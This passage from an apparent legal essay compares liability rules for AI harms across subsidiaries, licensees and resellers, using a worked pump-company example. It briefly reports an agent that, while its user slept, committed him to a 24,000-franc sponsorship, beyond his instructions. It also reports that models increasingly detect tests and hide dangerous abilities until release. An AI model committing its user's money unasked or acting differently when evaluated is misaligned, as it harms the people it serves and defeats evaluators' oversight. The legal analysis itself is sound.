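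Akey and Appel also defined a parent as a company with at least half the voting shares, so their results are not direct evidence about licensees or API customers. Brooks's oil companies are a closer comparison, but an oil company could bring its shipping in-house, while a developer can hardly take over every hospital, bank and toy company that uses its model.

There appears to be no similar study of AI companies, and one would be difficult to carry out. American factories must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, and that systematic data on even well-documented harms are limited. In February 2026, most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary.

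Recent legal research on AI has mostly been about how to divide responsibility. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts use the log of what a person asked an AI agent to do, and what the agent did, to find where the agent exceeded its instructions. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs to sponsor an event. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose mapping the people, companies and AI systems involved to divide blame among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. Both methods could help a court decide who was careless, but neither paper measures whether liability makes developers more careful.

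### Remedies for three kinds of deployer

The best rule depends on the developer's relationship with the deployer. The table compares how five proposals would apply to a subsidiary, a licensee whose products the developer reviews, and a reseller whose customers the developer has never met.

| Proposal | Subsidiary | Close licensee | Arm's-length reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty based on power to control | Strong: staying out is no defence | Useful, but the developer may give up its powers | Too wide unless limited to known dangers |
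| Strict liability | Strong: pays victims and encourages care | Workable if the price reflects the risk | May lead developers to refuse risky customers |
| Compulsory insurance | Useful if the whole group might fail | Good: the developer can check the policy | Good, if somebody checks before giving access |
| Fault-sharing | Weak if the parent's share is small | Good if both companies can pay | Poor if the deployer is insolvent |
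| Safe harbour for monitoring | Poor unless parents that stay out are liable | Good: encourages safety reviews | Useful for screening, but not for ignored warnings |

**A duty based on power to control** would remove the incentive to stay out of a subsidiary's operations, because the pump company's parent would owe the patients a duty either way. Before *Bestfoods*, some American courts used a rule of this kind, the power test, to decide liability for clean-up costs. Wilson thinks such a duty goes too far, because limited liability and separate personality require something more, such as real control of the operation or a mistake in a group policy.

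That objection is stronger for an ordinary holding company than for a parent whose duty covers only products that could obviously cause serious injury. The parent would still be liable only if it had been careless. A licensor is different because its powers come from a contract it can rewrite. If a right to approve each new version created a duty, the developer might delete the clause and stop reviewing the product. For API customers, a duty based on power alone would cover every business the developer could cut off. It makes more sense to require the developer to act when it learns of a particular danger, as when the doctor wrote about the triage chatbot.

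Under strict liability, the group would pay for the tests, because its expected cost would be £2.6 million with them and £4 million without. The patients would also receive compensation if the accident happened despite the tests. The EU already imposes strict liability on makers of defective products, but a wider version could make a parent pay for its subsidiary's accidents even if the parent had not made the product. This wider rule is reasonable for a parent that takes the subsidiary's profits, but harder to justify for a developer that receives small fees from a distant reseller and cannot see how the final customer uses the model. Such a developer might refuse to supply healthcare customers at all.

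**Compulsory insurance.** The pump company could satisfy this requirement by buying £35 million of cover to add to its own £5 million. If the insurer could see whether the company had run the tests, a fair premium would be £3.5 million without them and close to nothing with them, because a careful company would not be liable. The company would therefore run the tests. But if the insurer charged the same premium either way, insurance would compensate the patients but not help prevent their injuries.

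Companies often buy too little insurance when it is voluntary. In 1990 an underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman that its standard business policies typically had limits of $300,000 to $1 million per accident, and that only a tenth of firms bought extra cover. Those figures are old, but a company with few assets still has little reason to insure for more than it can lose. AI insurers also lack the data to calculate premiums, a problem Bengio and colleagues describe.

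Developers could help by asking for proof of insurance before they grant access. In 1977 an American appeals court gave companies a reason to do this when it held that a business could be liable for hiring a contractor too poor to pay for its accidents, though, as Brooks notes, the court abandoned the rule in 1993. A similar rule for AI could require a cloud company to check a medical deployer's insurance when the deployer opens an account. This would protect patients even if the developer never learned the deployer's name.

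Under fault-sharing, each company pays only for its own share of the fault, and the developer's share can be too small to change its behaviour. Suppose a court would hold an independent developer 10 per cent responsible for the pump accident. The developer would owe £4 million if the accident happened, but its expected cost without the tests would be only £0.4 million, so it would not spend £1 million on them. The patients would receive £4 million from the developer and £5 million from the deployer, leaving them £31 million short.

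English law mostly avoids this by letting a victim recover everything from either company. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar exception for American states that have moved away from that rule, making anyone who carelessly deployed or used generative AI jointly liable for the whole loss. Their mock jurors rarely changed their findings of fault after learning about such rules, so the researchers saw little risk that juries would manipulate the percentages they assigned. But the proposal covers deployers and users, and the researchers treat the division of liability between developer and deployer as mainly a matter for contracts. Such contracts don't help the patients if the deployer is insolvent, so the exception would have to include careless developers too.

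A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet a stated standard. Mukherjee and Chang cite Jennifer Arlen, a legal scholar who argues in her work on corporate crime that a company's liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. An AI developer might gain protection by testing its subsidiaries' products, keeping logs and acting on complaints.

A safe harbour would remove one deterrent to monitoring, the risk that a court will, with hindsight, blame a careful parent. Suppose courts made this mistake after one accident in four. A parent that got involved and ran the tests would then expect to pay £1.4 million, which the safe harbour would reduce to £1 million. Staying out would still cost only £0.5 million, so the safe harbour would achieve little unless parents that do not monitor are liable.

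A narrower protection would probably be better for harms caused through licensees and API customers. Claimants could not use a developer's safety reviews or traffic screening alone as evidence that it had taken on a duty. The developer would remain liable if it found a serious danger and ignored it, but it could look for problems without taking responsibility for everything it might see.

The standard would be hard to write. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would expect developers to build agents that check the limits of their instructions and keep reliable logs, and a court could verify both fairly easily. Test results are less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not appear until after release. A developer could then avoid liability for an unsafe model because the model had passed every required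 test.
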